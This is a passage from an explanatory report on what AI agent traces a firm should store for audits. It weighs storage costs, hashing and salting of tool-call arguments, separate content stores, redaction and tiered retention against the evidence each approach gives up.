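The last row uses the 524-byte average that Shah and Kathrotia measured for their records. The second row works only while the context keeps growing. When the harness condenses the context, the firm also has to save the condensed version.

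At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, even the 252 GB would cost about $5 a month. A company with a thousand times as many runs would pay about $5,000. Backups would add to this, and services that index traces for fast search usually charge much more per gigabyte. If the agent also saved a 1 MB screenshot with each call, that would add 200 GB a month.

The ISO/IEC draft notes that logging can also slow a system down and make it more complex. People have to control access to the logs, answer deletion requests, and review them. For a firm the size of the one in this example, that work would probably cost far more than storing the logs.

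### Keeping less, and what it gives up

A firm would do well to start with the claim it expects to defend. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the March emails, the gateway has to record each email's sender, recipient, time and attachment hash, but not its text. If the firm also wants to show that no email contained a passport number, someone has to keep the text or check it before sending.

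*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a gateway that logs every tool call but replaces sensitive arguments with hashes. If someone later disputes a payment of €4,812.50, the firm supplies the amount and the auditor checks that it matches the logged hash. This fails if nobody has kept the amount. A plain hash also gives short values little protection. There are only a million possible amounts below €10,000, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match.

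The usual remedy is to hash each value together with a secret random number. But two logs that use different random numbers will have different hashes for the same recipient, so an auditor cannot match the entries without those numbers. An auditor also cannot tell from a hash whether an address was external or an amount was below a limit. Racioppi's design therefore stores the result of each rule check, but the auditor has to trust that the gateway checked correctly. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

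OpenTelemetry recommends keeping text in a separate content store, with only a reference to it in the log. This approach gives up the least evidence, and the firm can give engineers the log while letting only a few investigators open the text. However, the text can still be stolen, and whoever runs the store can delete it. A hash in the main log would reveal changes to a document but couldn't restore a deleted one. Outside auditors may also have trouble getting access because, according to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft allows third-party access only if the recipient has permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

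Software can redact names, account numbers and keys before it saves a trace. The redacted text is lost permanently, so the choice of replacement matters a lot. If the software replaces a passport number with "[passport number]", the record still shows that the email broke the firm's rule. If it replaces each client's name with a fixed code such as "client-17", an auditor can still follow one client through several runs. Both methods depend on the software recognizing the sensitive text, and neither would catch a phrase such as "the only dentist in the village", which identifies someone without naming them.

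A firm could delete the full text of ordinary runs after a month and keep only small action records. If a complaint about an email arrives in the third month, the auditor can still check whether the agent was authorized to send it, but not which instructions the model had when it chose the recipient. The firm should stop deleting text as soon as it learns of a dispute, but that won't preserve the records of harm nobody has noticed yet.

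The firm could save complete traces only for runs that take consequential actions, such as sending an external email, moving money or deleting data. It's often unclear at the start whether a run will do any of these, so the harness has to hold the full trace until the run ends and then save or discard it. The list of consequential actions will also be incomplete at first. The ISO/IEC draft says developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European draft has a section on continually reassessing what to log.

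The firm can combine several of these. Suppose one run in ten includes a consequential action:

| Record | Retention | Held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Action records for every run | Five years | 6 GB |
| Full text of runs with a consequential action | Six months | 25 GB (6,000 runs) |
| Full text of all other runs | One month | 38 GB (9,000 runs) |

A thief who broke into the content store would then get the full text of 15,000 runs instead of 60,000. The firm could still check every March email against its grants five years later if it kept the grant and gateway logs that long.

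The firm would lose much of its ability to show that something never happened, for example that a client's record never influenced an email. A routine run might have put text from that record into the agent's memory months earlier, and the trace of that run would be gone. The firm should therefore treat writing to memory as a consequential action and keep the traces of those runs for as long as the memory exists.
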